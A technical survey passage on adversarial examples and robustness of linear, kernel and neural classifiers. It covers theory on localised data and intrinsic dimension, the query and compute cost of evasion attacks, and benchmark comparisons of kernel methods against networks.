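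A classifier can be robust in high dimensions only if the data are localised, meaning that at least one class has nearly all its probability in a tiny part of the input space. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1 and a classifier is robust to ℓ2 perturbations of length ε on nearly all of them. In each class, the inputs where it is robust must lie at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to that class. Removing a layer of thickness ε from the region leaves at most a fraction (1 − ε)ᵈ of its volume, which is about 10⁻³⁶ for ε = 0.1 and d = 784.

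Concentration in a tiny volume doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same tiny set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on separation. If each class has a set that contains nearly all its inputs, and few of those inputs come within 2ε of another class's set, then a robust classifier exists. It assigns each class all points within ε of that class's set. The proof doesn't show how to learn this classifier from data, and the classifier need not be linear. For example, the images of vertical and horizontal lines with equal class averages are localised and well separated, but no linear classifier can tell them apart.

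In one of Pal and colleagues' examples, a linear classifier is enough for robustness. All inputs lie on a unit sphere. The first class occupies a cap around a point P, with distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Pal and colleagues place a flat boundary at the edge of the cap, so an attack of size 0.01 can push a tenth of the first class across it. Moving the boundary out to a distance of 0.8 from P makes the classifier far more robust, because the first class is then at least 0.7 from the boundary and, for d = 784, nearly all of the second class lies about 1.57 from P. Only about one input in a million is within 0.6 of the boundary.

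This doesn't contradict Shafahi and colleagues' theorem, because the first class's density is unbounded and the classifier assigns more than half the sphere to the second class.

### The same images at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real image classes are localised, using photographs of vegetable seeds (15 classes), photographs of food (30 classes) and pictures from ten image generators, labelled by generator. For each class, they fitted a box around all the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and computed λ = −ln(volume)/d.

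For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the typical side of the box shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The other two sets showed the same trend. At λ = 2.91, Shafahi and colleagues' bound is uninformative until the typical change per pixel reaches about 0.96, nearly the full range from black to white.

The volumes are uncertain. A box in 27,648 dimensions has zero volume unless it contains more than 27,648 images, and the seed set has only 300 per class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. They describe this as a numerical device, since such variants may not represent the whole class. They also did not measure whether the classes are well separated, which they consider intractable for real images.

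They then trained networks on the same images at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per edge. They used three convolutional networks (MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50) and a small network on top of CLIP, a pre-trained image encoder. Each had either no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression or denoising. In total they trained 192 networks, none of which was a linear or kernel classifier.

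Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used a gradient attack to search for the smallest successful perturbation of each image. They report the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value, that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it output a chosen one. The table gives their results for the most robust network at each resolution, with targeted results averaged over the target classes.

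The ℓ2 length is the square root of d times the MSE. Each pixel has three colour values, so d is 12,288 for a 64 × 64 image and 480,000 for a 400 × 400 image.

| Images | Attack | MSE at 64, in millionths | MSE at 400, in millionths | ℓ2 length at 64 | ℓ2 length at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | untargeted | 667 | 43 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Seeds | targeted | 2,550 | 97 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Food | untargeted | 315 | 57 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
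| Food | targeted | 1,120 | 149 | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| Generated | untargeted | 71 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Generated | targeted | 246 | 13 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as the dimension grows. In every row, the perturbation's MSE falls, which supports this, but its ℓ2 length increases. The MSE is the fairer measure for images with the same content. If a classifier did not use the extra detail, the ℓ2 length would grow by a factor of 6.25, like the length of the images. For untargeted attacks it grew by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.7, so the larger networks were more vulnerable relative to the size of their inputs. They were still harder to fool with a perturbation of fixed ℓ2 length.

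The results for individual networks also matter, because the most robust network often differs between resolutions. On the food images, the ℓ2 length of untargeted attacks grew with resolution for all 16 combinations of network and defence. On the generated images, it grew for all eight EfficientNet and CLIP combinations, but fell for seven of the eight MobileNet and ResNet combinations and stayed the same for the other. For MobileNet with adversarial training, it fell from 0.93 to 0.32. In the seven cases where the length fell, the attack became easier by either measure.

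Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also bounded the extra distance that targeted attacks need. The target class may fill much less than half the cube, so the attacker needs enough additional distance for half the points in the cube to reach it. If every class fills at least a share V of the cube, this additional ℓ2 distance is at most about √(ln(1/V)/π) in any dimension, or 0.93 for 15 equal regions. The ℓ2 norms of the images grow with dimension, so the extra distance becomes negligible in comparison.

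This theorem also requires a limited peak density, so it doesn't explain the measurements on localised classes. The gap between targeted and untargeted attacks shrank on all three sets in MSE, but in ℓ2 length it shrank only for the seeds, from 2.7 to 2.3. It grew from 1.7 to 3.2 for the food and from 0.8 to 1.2 for the generated images.

### Directions that the training data never use

When classes are localised, a robust classifier can exist, but training may not find it. One reason is the gap between the input dimension and the data's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe how the data vary near a point. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of photographs of dogs and churches at several resolutions. As higher resolution raised d from 12,288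 to 307,200, one estimate rose only from 29 to 31.

For a linear classifier, we can work out what training does with the unused directions. As with the enlarged images, each gradient step only adds multiples of training inputs to the weights, so after any number of steps the weight vector is

w = w₀ + Σ cᵢ xᵢ,

where w₀ contains the starting weights and the cᵢ are numbers that depend on the training. The sum lies in the span of the training inputs, the set of all their weighted sums. Any part of w₀ perpendicular to that span stays exactly as it was. Call this part w⊥. It has no effect on the score of any input in the span, so neither the training loss nor the accuracy on similar test inputs reveals it. A border pixel that is black in every training image is a simple case, since its weight never changes.

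An attacker can leave the span of the training inputs by moving x along w⊥. A perturbation of length ε in either direction changes the score by ε‖w⊥‖₂, so the distance from x to the boundary is at most |f(x)|/‖w⊥‖₂. If the starting weights are random with variance 1/d and the training inputs span k dimensions, ‖w⊥‖₂ is about √((d − k)/d).

With d = 784, k = 153 and a score of 2, an attack of length 2.2 is enough if pixel limits don't interfere. If d rises to 78,400 while k and the score stay the same, the required length falls slightly, to 2.0. An input with coordinates of typical size 1 becomes ten times as long, so the attack's length falls from 8% of the input's length to 0.7%.

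This weakness comes from the random start. If training begins at w₀ = 0, w⊥ is zero, as it is for a support vector machine. Weight decay also removes w⊥, because every step multiplies it by a number slightly below 1 and the training points add nothing to it. The weakness differs from boundary tilting caused by overfitting, in which training itself adds weight along directions where the data vary slightly.

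Kernel classifiers of the usual form, Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b, have no weights left over from initialization. Suppose an input x lies in the span of the training inputs xᵢ and a perturbation δ is perpendicular to that span. With a polynomial kernel, δ doesn't change any inner product x·xᵢ, so the score stays the same. With a Gaussian kernel, δ multiplies every kernel value by the same factor, exp(−γ‖δ‖²). The kernel sum shrinks but keeps its sign, so δ can change the prediction only if b has the opposite sign.

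Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the leftover weights also make networks with one hidden layer vulnerable when training changes only that layer. If a constant share of the input directions is unused and enough hidden units are active, an attack whose length is proportional to the score changes the predicted class. The same direction or its reverse works for every input in the data's subspace. The theorem requires far more unused directions than hidden units, and its condition, taken literally, allows at most three hidden units for d = 784.

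Melamed and colleagues projected MNIST onto a 32-dimensional subspace of the 784-dimensional pixel space and trained three-layer networks on the result. Smaller initial weights in the first layer increased the distance to the decision boundary for unrestricted attacks and for attacks perpendicular to the subspace, but had almost no effect on the distance for attacks within it.

Haldar and colleagues object that this weakness fades if training continues long enough. Once a network classifies every training point correctly, the logistic loss keeps increasing the trained part of the weights, so the leftover part eventually becomes negligible by comparison. The same holds for a linear classifier on separable data, whose scores grow without limit while w⊥ stays fixed.

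Haldar and colleagues propose a different cause of vulnerability, one that persists after full training. In their model, the data form clusters, each with a small random shift into the otherwise unused directions. These shifts help to identify the cluster, so training gives them weight, and an attacker can imitate them. Starting the weights at zero doesn't help, because the shifts lie inside the span of the training data. For networks with one hidden layer and nearly perpendicular cluster centres, they proved that as the number of unused directions grows, the ℓ∞ size of the required attack tends to zero, while its ℓ2 size levels off.

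To test this, they added grey borders to MNIST images, which increases d without adding information. The ℓ2 length needed to fool the trained convolutional networks fell and then levelled off, whereas a network that ignored the border would need the same perturbation as before. They also trained ResNet-18 networks on the dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per edge. The networks became more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks as resolution increased, although copying pixels alone would leave the ℓ∞ distance unchanged.

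## How many queries and how much computation an attack needs

How hard it is to find the smallest adversarial perturbation depends on more than its size. Near a flat boundary in high dimension, an attacker who knows the weights can compute the shortest ℓ2 perturbation directly, while random perturbations twice as long almost never succeed. An attacker who knows the model needs only computing time, but one who doesn't must also submit queries, which the classifier's owner can charge for, limit or notice.

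### Computation with full knowledge of the model

Computing a linear classifier's score takes d multiplications and d additions. Computing the dual norm of w and the perturbation takes about d more operations each. The whole attack therefore takes about 4d operations, which is about 3,000 for d = 784 and about 600,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Box constraints may add a sorting step of order d log d operations.

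A kernel classifier has no single weight vector in input space, so each gradient requires a pass through the training points. With a Gaussian kernel, the attacker computes the squared distance from x to each of the n training points, then adds up the weighted differences xᵢ − x, which takes about 5nd operations in total. Points with a coefficient of zero can be skipped, which reduces the computation for support vector machines. A machine with 5,000 support vectors and d = 784 needs about 20 million operations per gradient, so 100 steps of PGD need about 2 billion, which takes a laptop a few seconds. Kernel ridge regression usually gives every training point a nonzero coefficient, so one gradient takes about 235 million operations with all 60,000 MNIST training images.

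For some kernels, an attacker can avoid summing over the training points every time they compute a gradient. For the kernel (x·z)², the sum Σ αᵢ(x·xᵢ)² equals x·Ax, where A is a d × d matrix that the attacker computes once from the training points and the coefficients αᵢ. Each gradient is then 2Ax, which takes about 615,000 multiplications for d = 784, however many training points there are. Summing over 60,000 training points would take about 94 million multiplications per gradient.

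These figures are for running a gradient attack. Finding the smallest perturbation can take far longer, since the problem is NP-hard even for some degree-2 polynomial scores.

### Recovering a linear classifier from its scores

An attacker who can see scores needs d + 1 queries to recover a linear classifier exactly. The score of an all-black image, with every pixel at 0, is b. Turning pixel i white changes the score by wᵢ, so one more query for each pixel gives all the weights. For d = 784, this takes 785 queries. The attacker can then compute the best perturbation of any image in any norm without more queries.

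An attacker needs at least d + 1 queries to determine an arbitrary linear classifier, because each score gives one linear equation and there are d + 1 unknowns. If the classifier returns a probability p from logistic regression, the attacker recovers the score as log(p/(1 − p)). Rounding the output gives little protection. With scores rounded to two decimals, each recovered weight is off by at most 0.01, which is a tenth of the size of each weight in the 784-weight example.

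### When only the label is visible

A label shows only which side of the boundary an input is on, so the attacker has to find the boundary first. If the attacker has an input x and another input z with the opposite label, the line from x to z crosses the boundary. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries locate a boundary point to within a thousandth of the distance between x and z. The number of queries hardly depends on the dimension d. If the distance grows as √d, the same absolute precision takes one more query each time d quadruples.

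Finding the direction of w takes many more queries. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave a method that measures one weight at a time. It starts with one malicious and one legitimate example and changes the malicious example's features one by one to match the legitimate one until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so the attacker can set this weight to +1 or −1.

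The attacker bisects along the same feature to find a point almost on the boundary, then changes that feature by 1 to reach a point whose score is almost exactly 1 in size. From that point, the attacker changes each of the other features alone, doubling the change until the label flips and then bisecting to find the smallest change that flips it. If a feature has to change by 4, its weight is a quarter the size of the first feature's. At ten queries per feature, the method takes about 8,600 queries for d = 784, including up to 784 to find the first feature.

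Lowd and Meek proved that, for any chosen precision ε, this method finds every weight to within a factor of 1 + ε, and that the number of queries grows only polynomially. They measured the size of an attack as a weighted sum of the absolute changes to each feature, a weighted ℓ1 norm. The smallest attack changes only the feature whose classifier weight is largest relative to its coefficient in this norm, so approximate classifier weights are enough to find an attack within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest.

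Features that are either present or absent make the problem harder, because the attacker can't change them gradually. A word with a tiny weight can affect the label only if some combination of other words brings the score very close to the threshold. Finding such a combination resembles finding a set of numbers with a given sum, and Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. If every change counts equally, the attacker can still find an attack with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using polynomially many queries and without knowing every weight. Lowd and Meek's algorithm does this by starting from a legitimate example and repeatedly undoing one change or replacing two changes with one.

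Any method that sees only labels needs roughly d queries or more to recover the weights of a general linear classifier. Each label carries at most one bit, and the boundary depends on d independent numbers (the weights and b, up to scale). Learning each number to seven binary digits therefore takes at least 7d queries.

An attacker can also estimate all the weights together. Starting at a boundary point, the attacker takes a small step in a random direction u, and the label shows whether w·u is positive or negative. If it is negative, the attacker reverses u. Averaging many of these directions reinforces the part along w, while the other parts tend to cancel. After m queries in d dimensions, the overlap between the average and w is about

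0.8 / √(0.64 + d/m).

With m = d, the overlap is 0.62. To reach 0.9, the attacker needs about 6.7d queries, or 5,200 for d = 784. An attacker who moves along an estimate with that overlap reaches a flat boundary after 1/0.9 = 1.11 times the smallest ℓ2 distance. The same method works near a curved boundary if the steps are short enough, but the attacker must repeat it as the direction changes.

### Evading a classifier without learning its boundary

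*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that an attacker often doesn't need to recover the boundary. The paper studied classifiers for which at least one class is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the class stays inside it. Both classes of a linear classifier are convex. A detector that accepts only inputs inside a ball also qualifies, as does a classifier with the kernel (x·z)² if all its coefficients αᵢ have the same sign. Classifiers with a Gaussian kernel often don't qualify, since neither class has to be convex.

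Suppose the malicious class is convex, and the attacker wants to get a malicious input past the detector with the smallest ℓ1 change. The set of perturbations with ℓ1 size up to C has 2d corners, each changing one feature by C in one direction. If the detector labels all 2d corners malicious, everything between them is also malicious by convexity, so C is too small. If it labels any corner legitimate, the attacker has found a successful attack of size C. The attacker can therefore bisect on C, starting from a lower and an upper limit.

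For example, if the size of the smallest attack is known to lie between 0.1 and 100, seven rounds find an attack within 10% of that size. For d = 784, this takes at most 10,976 queries. The attacker can use fewer queries by dropping directions. If the classifier labels one corner legitimate at size C and another malicious, the second direction can't contain an attack smaller than C, so the attacker need not test it again.

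Nelson and colleagues improved the search by bisecting along a single direction for a few steps, then testing the other directions at the resulting size. With L rounds of bisection, this takes on the order of L + d√L queries, fewer than Lowd and Meek's method needs for linear classifiers. Nelson and colleagues also proved that any method needs at least d queries, and at least L, to guarantee success. Roughly, if the attacker has tested fewer than d points and the classifier labeled them all malicious, there is still a direction in which the boundary could be very close.

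The number of queries also depends on the norm. When the malicious class is convex, finding a near-minimal ℓ2 attack can take exponentially many queries in d, because an ℓ2 ball has no corners and the attacker may need exponentially many malicious points to surround it. When the legitimate class is convex, a randomised method needs only polynomially many queries for any convex cost, including the ℓ2 norm. Both classes of a linear classifier are convex, so it is easy to attack in either norm.

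Learning the whole boundary of a general convex class can take exponentially many queries, so it is sometimes much harder than evading the classifier. All these results assume the attacker can submit any feature vector, but a spammer, for example, may not be able to write an email for every combination of feature values.

### Estimating the gradient of a kernel classifier

With a kernel classifier, the attacker can't recover one set of weights and reuse it at every input. Instead, the attacker usually estimates the gradient at x from scores by finite differences. For each coordinate, the attacker submits one copy of x with that coordinate slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered, then divides the difference in score by the difference in the coordinate. This takes 2d queries per gradient. For d = 784, a 100-step attack takes 156,800 queries, compared with 785 to recover a linear classifier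 completely. Using the score at x instead of the lowered copies reduces the number to d + 1 per gradient, but the estimate is less accurate if the score curves.

SPSA needs only two queries for an estimate, which is approximately (g·Δ)Δ, where g is the gradient and Δ is the random vector of +1s and −1s. This estimate always points along Δ or directly against it, so its overlap with g is typically only about 1/√d, or 0.036 for d = 784. Averaging m estimates raises the overlap to about

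1 / √(1 + d/m).

With m = 49, the attacker uses 98 queries and gets an overlap of 0.24. With m = 784, the attacker uses 1,568 queries and gets 0.71, while finite differences give an almost exact gradient for the same number of queries. SPSA therefore doesn't make an accurate gradient cheaper. Its advantage is that the attacker can take many rough steps instead of a few accurate ones. If the gradient changes little along the way, the errors of successive steps partly cancel. (Researchers also use SPSA to check for gradient masking.)

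With a narrow kernel, finite differences can fail even when an attacker who knows the model can still compute the gradient. Take the two-point classifier exp(−γx²) − exp(−γ(x − 1)²) with γ = 40. The scores at x = 0.01 and x = −0.01 differ by about 10⁻¹⁷, which is too small to show up in a double-precision number close to 1. An attacker who knows the model can still compute the gradient at x = 0, because the formula doesn't subtract two nearly equal scores. Labels are more useful here than small score differences. If the attacker knows that x = 1 belongs to the other class, bisection between 0 and 1 finds the boundary at 0.5, as it would for a wide kernel. In many dimensions, this boundary point may be far from the nearest one, but the attacker can start improving the perturbation from there.

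### Attacks in a few directions

An attacker can also save queries by searching only a k-dimensional subspace of the input space. For a linear classifier, a perturbation in the subspace changes the score by its dot product with the projection of w onto the subspace. If the projection has length r, the smallest perturbation in the subspace that reaches the decision boundary has ℓ2 norm |f(x)|/r.

If the subspace is random, r follows from the same argument as for random noise. The squared component of w along a random direction averages ‖w‖₂²/d, so k perpendicular directions contribute k‖w‖₂²/d on average, and the projection keeps about √(k/d) of the length of w. For k = 49 and d = 784, this is √(1/16) = ¼, so the perturbation has to be about four times as long as it would without the restriction to the subspace.

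In the 784-weight example, choosing k random pixels has the same effect, because all the weights are equally large. With score access, the attacker needs one query for the original image and one for each pixel.

| Pixels the attacker may change | Queries | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 785 | 0.71 | 0.026 |
| 196 | 197 | 1.43 | 0.10 |
| 49 | 50 | 2.86 | 0.41 |

The ℓ∞ distance grows faster, in proportion to d/k, because the attacker cannot use the pixels outside the chosen set. With only 16 pixels, each would have to change by 1.25, more than its full range. If most of the weights are zero, a random set of pixels may include none with nonzero weight, whereas the projection of w onto a subspace spanned by k random directions still has about √(k/d) times the length of w.

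Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested whether neural networks follow the same rule. They attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each image, they chose a random set of coordinates and ran 16 steps of PGD on those coordinates alone, for many values of k and ε. They measured how often the network gave a wrong answer afterwards. (This counts images that the network got wrong before the attack, which are about 27% for ImageNet.)

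For attacks with an ℓp limit, the linear calculation predicts that success depends only on

ε (k/d)^(1/q),

where ℓq is the dual norm. The exponent is ½ for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ∞. When Godfrey and colleagues plotted success against this quantity, the curves for different values of k nearly coincided on all three datasets. This supports the idea that the networks behave almost linearly over the distances that an attack covers. Success fell markedly only once k dropped below about 10% of d, but the formula contains no threshold at 10%. A likely reason is that many of the budgets were much larger than an unrestricted attack needs, so the attacker could lose most of the coordinates and still succeed.

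The rule worked less well for ℓ1. An ℓ1 attack on a linear classifier uses only the largest available weight, so the effect of restricting the attack to fewer pixels depends on how the weights vary. If all the weights are equal, the restriction does not make the perturbation larger. If they follow a normal distribution, Godfrey and colleagues' estimate implies that restricting the attack to 49 of 784 pixels makes the perturbation about 1.4 times as large. This estimate matched the results for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for medium-sized ones. Godfrey and colleagues also suspected that their ℓ1 attack did not always find the best perturbation.

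An attacker can use far fewer queries by choosing directions well instead of at random. If the training inputs and x all lie in a known k-dimensional subspace, so does the gradient at x of a classifier with a polynomial or Gaussian kernel. The attacker can then estimate the gradient with about k queries instead of d, without a larger ℓ2 perturbation. When MNIST images are enlarged by copying pixels, a linear support vector machine gives every copy of a pixel the same weight. An attacker who changes all copies of a pixel together can recover the classifier with 785 queries at any resolution.

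### How often a subspace attack succeeds

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the linear calculation to curved boundaries. They define the fooling rate of a subspace as the share of positively classified inputs that an attacker can push across the boundary with a perturbation inside the subspace of ℓ2 length at most ε. The fooling rate depends on the score-to-gradient ratio at each input and on the alignment A, the fraction of the gradient's length that remains after projection onto the subspace. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space has an alignment of about √(k/d).

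For a linear classifier, the attack succeeds exactly when the score-to-gradient ratio is at most Aε. Dohmatob and colleagues prove a lower bound on the fooling rate for classifiers whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L. If β is a chosen minimum gradient norm and the budget ε is at most Aβ/L, the fooling rate is at least the share of inputs with a ratio of at most Aε/2, minus the share with alignment below A and the share with gradient norm below β. The factor of ½ allows for the gradient becoming weaker along the path. If the score is convex and the alignment never exceeds A, they also prove that the fooling rate can't exceed the share of inputs with a ratio of at most Aε.

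Suppose a linear classifier has b = 0 and its inputs have 10,000 independent standard normal coordinates, so that a typical input has length 100. An attacker restricted to 100 random directions (1% of the input dimension) can flip about 68% of the positive inputs with perturbations of length at most 10, a tenth of the typical input length.

The theorem also applies to Gaussian kernels, since their gradients change at a bounded rate. But it guarantees little when the kernel is narrow, because the score-to-gradient ratio can then be far larger than the true distance to the boundary.

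Dohmatob and colleagues tested their bounds mainly on neural networks. For a convolutional network that distinguishes 0s from 8s in MNIST, PGD in random subspaces always fooled at least as large a share of inputs as the bound predicted. They also computed gradients at 1,000 inputs and found the direction with which these gradients were most aligned. Perturbations along this single direction soon fooled many other inputs as the budget grew. A linear classifier is the extreme case, because its gradients all have the same direction, so a one-dimensional subspace (k = 1) is enough.

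These results help explain why some black-box attacks need so few coordinates. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, an attack that tests randomly chosen coordinates. On ImageNet, where d is about 150,000, it changed as few as 1,665 coordinates and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time. If the score were linear, restricting the attack to 1,665 random directions would make the smallest ℓ2 perturbation about 9.5 times as long. This longer perturbation can still be short compared with the image if the unrestricted one is tiny.

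### Replacing queries with a substitute classifier

Attackers who have data similar to the target's training data can train a surrogate model and compute the perturbation from that. For linear classifiers with an ℓ2 limit, the length needed again depends on the overlap between the surrogate's weights and the target's. If the overlap is 0.8, a perturbation along the surrogate's weights must be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as long as the shortest one that works. The attacker doesn't know exactly where the target's boundary is, so it may be worth making the perturbation longer or using a few queries to check.

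In experiments on malicious PDF files, Biggio and colleagues trained each target classifier on 500 files and each surrogate on 100 different files from the same source, labelled by the target. The attacker knew the features and the type of classifier but not the target's coefficients or training data. Without the density term, attacks computed from the surrogate evaded linear and Gaussian-kernel support vector machines only slightly less often than attacks computed from the target itself.

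The attacker trained the surrogate with 100 label queries, about one for each of the roughly 100 keywords that the classifiers counted. Biggio and colleagues got similar results without these queries when they trained the surrogates on the true labels, because the targets classified almost all of those files correctly.

Few files were enough for the linear classifiers, perhaps partly because adding 5 to 10 keywords usually evaded the target. A surrogate that ranks the best few keywords correctly can therefore produce a good attack even if its other weights are wrong. An ℓ∞ attack on an image uses the sign of every pixel's weight, so it needs a surrogate that gets most of the signs right, especially those of the largest weights.

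## How kernel choice, tuning and training change robustness

No formula gives the distance from an input to a kernel classifier's boundary, so researchers compare these classifiers by attacking them. An attack can miss a small adversarial perturbation that exists, which makes the classifier seem more robust than it is. Yadav and colleagues used attacks to compare kernel classifiers with neural networks on eight datasets. Three contain greyscale images with d = 784: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and QMNIST (an extended version of MNIST). SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 have d = 3,072, and the other three are tables of facts about people or websites.

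Yadav and colleagues trained a support vector machine, kernel logistic regression (KLR) and kernel ridge regression (KRR) with each of the two main kernels, Laplace and Gaussian. The neural networks were fully connected networks, LeNet (a small convolutional network) and WideResNet-28-10 (a much larger one). Within each type, they chose the model with the highest clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) on validation data. They then attacked it with 100 steps of PGD and with AutoPGD, and reported the lower of the two robust accuracies.

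### Kernel classifiers against networks

The table gives robust accuracy under PGD, in percent, for several ℓ∞ budgets.

| Classifier | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, clean | KMNIST, 12/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 | KMNIST, 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace KRR | 90.3 | 66.3 | 92.6 | 82.5 | 69.5 | 13.5 |
| Laplace KLR | 88.2 | 73.0 | 92.3 | 79.2 | 62.6 | 12.5 |
| Laplace support vector machine | 90.0 | 69.1 | 90.5 | 76.8 | 60.4 | 11.4 |
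| Gaussian support vector machine | 89.6 | 50.7 | 93.1 | 74.4 | 49.5 | 3.9 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 95.5 | 80.2 | 57.6 | 4.1 |
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.02 | 98.6 | 84.2 | 30.7 | 0.05 |

On FashionMNIST, every kernel classifier in the table was far more robust than both networks and lost at most 5.4 points of clean accuracy. On KMNIST, WideResNet was the most accurate at perturbation budgets up to 12/255, and the Laplace kernels led only at larger budgets. The Gaussian support vector machine did worse than LeNet in every KMNIST column.

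Gaussian KLR was by far the most accurate at the largest of these budgets. On KMNIST at 40/255 it kept 73.4% accuracy, against 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet, 20.1% for an adversarially trained fully connected network and 12.5% for Gaussian KRR. Yadav and colleagues give two figures for the Gaussian support vector machine, 16.2% in this comparison and 3.9% in a separate table. Gaussian KLR's clean accuracy was among the lowest, at 87.0% on FashionMNIST and 97.5% on QMNIST, compared with 90.5% and 98.9% for LeNet, and it ranked similarly on KMNIST.

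The comparison with the adversarially trained networks needs care, because they were trained on KMNIST attacks of size 16/255 and then tested on attacks 2.5 times as large. The 61-point gap in robust accuracy between Gaussian KLR and Gaussian KRR is harder to explain, since both use the same family of kernels on the same images. Yadav and colleagues tuned the ridge penalty for KRR but the learning rate for KLR, so the two classifiers may differ in how closely they fit the training data, as well as in loss and length scale. Either these differences have a large effect on robustness, or the attacks worked much better on one classifier than on the other.

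Robust accuracy also depends on clean accuracy, because an image that a model misclassifies without any perturbation counts against it at every budget. To remove this effect, Yadav and colleagues took 388 FashionMNIST test images that all the models classified correctly and used bisection to estimate each image's ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary. For the median image, the estimate was larger for Gaussian KLR than for LeNet or a fully connected network, even after adversarial training at 8/255. On 423 KMNIST images, the median distance ratio was nearly 2. The test still relies on the same gradient attack, however, and the estimate rises whenever the attack fails to find an adversarial example that exists.

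### Harder images and tables

The kernels' advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where Yadav and colleagues tested five pairs of classes, such as airplanes against frogs and dogs against ships. Kernel classifiers beat fully connected networks on four of the five pairs, by up to 4 percentage points, whereas on one FashionMNIST pair, T-shirts and bags, Gaussian KLR led the fully connected network by 70 points at a budget of 20/255. On CIFAR-10, LeNet did about as well as the kernels under ℓ2 attacks and better under ℓ∞ attacks, although Yadav and colleagues write in their summary that kernels were consistently more robust than both types of network there.

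On the tables, an attacker has to produce valid entries, such as whole numbers where the column requires them. Yadav and colleagues used an attack that respects such constraints and reported accuracy only for the entries that satisfied them. At the smallest budget, the results were:

| Classifier | Phishing websites | Bank marketing | Adult income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 42.0% | 84.3% | 64.2% |
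| KRR | 31.1% | 85.7% | 51.2% |
| Recursive feature machine | 63.5% | 75.0% | 38.0% |

The recursive feature machine is a kernel classifier that learns which input directions matter. After each round of training, it averages the outer products of the score's gradients over the training points. It then uses the resulting matrix to stretch the inputs along directions in which the score changes quickly. Each of the two kernel methods beat the neural network on one tabular dataset, but neither beat it on the Adult dataset.

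Stretching the inputs can raise clean accuracy but reduce robustness, probably because it makes the score steeper in the directions an attacker would choose. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a Gaussian kernel classifier from 62.6% to 82.5%. The stretched version was still slightly more accurate than the original under perturbations of size 2/255 (56.6% against 53.9%), but less accurate at 8/255 (21.3% against 34.4%). With Laplace kernels, robust accuracy fell as the number of rounds increased.

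### Length scale, smoothness and ridge penalty

Yadav and colleagues then varied one setting at a time. For Laplace KRR, a shorter length scale σ generally lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy under strong attacks. For the Gaussian kernel, the effect depended more on the dataset and did not always go in one direction.

One comparison used four Matérn kernels of increasing smoothness, from Laplace (ν = 1/2) to Gaussian (ν = ∞), with a fixed length scale and ridge penalty. Smoother kernels were less robust on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, while FashionMNIST showed no clear pattern. Changing the ridge penalty made little difference until it was large. A large penalty improved robustness to strong attacks on the three greyscale datasets, but not consistently on SVHN, and it reduced clean accuracy.

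The result for length scale is the hardest to interpret, because a short length scale also weakens the gradients that the attacks follow. As σ approaches zero in KRR, the kernel matrix, which holds the kernel values between all pairs of training points, approaches the identity matrix. With b = 0, each coefficient then approaches its training point's label divided by 1 + λ, where λ is the ridge penalty. The coefficients all approach the same size, so the nearest training point dominates the sum and the classifier gives the input that point's class.

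Suppose an input is a distance a from the nearest training point of its own class and c from the nearest point of another class. By the triangle inequality, this limiting classifier's boundary is at least (c − a)/2 away from the input. That distance doesn't depend on σ. Once the kernel is narrow enough for the nearest point to dominate, reducing σ further hardly moves the boundary but continues to shrink the gradients. If measured robust accuracy keeps rising after that, it is probably because the attacks are failing.

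Before that stage, a shorter length scale can change the boundary, so some of the measured gain may be real. Laplace gradients fade more slowly with distance than Gaussian ones. With σ = 1, a training point 10 units away has a kernel value of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ under the Laplace kernel and 2 × 10⁻²² under the Gaussian.

For KLR, Yadav and colleagues searched over length scales of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, which for the Gaussian kernel correspond to precisions γ of 2, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.03. If the kernels received pixel values between 0 and 1, three of these four precisions are at or above the value at which Han and Rubinstein's gradient attack flipped fewer than 15% of MNIST 3s and 4s. Han and Rubinstein showed on ten-class MNIST that a different attack can succeed against such a kernel. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel classifiers,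 but consider this unlikely because the kernels should give smooth losses. However, smoothness does not rule out this problem, because a narrow Gaussian kernel is smooth and its gradient can still vanish.

### What the black-box check can detect

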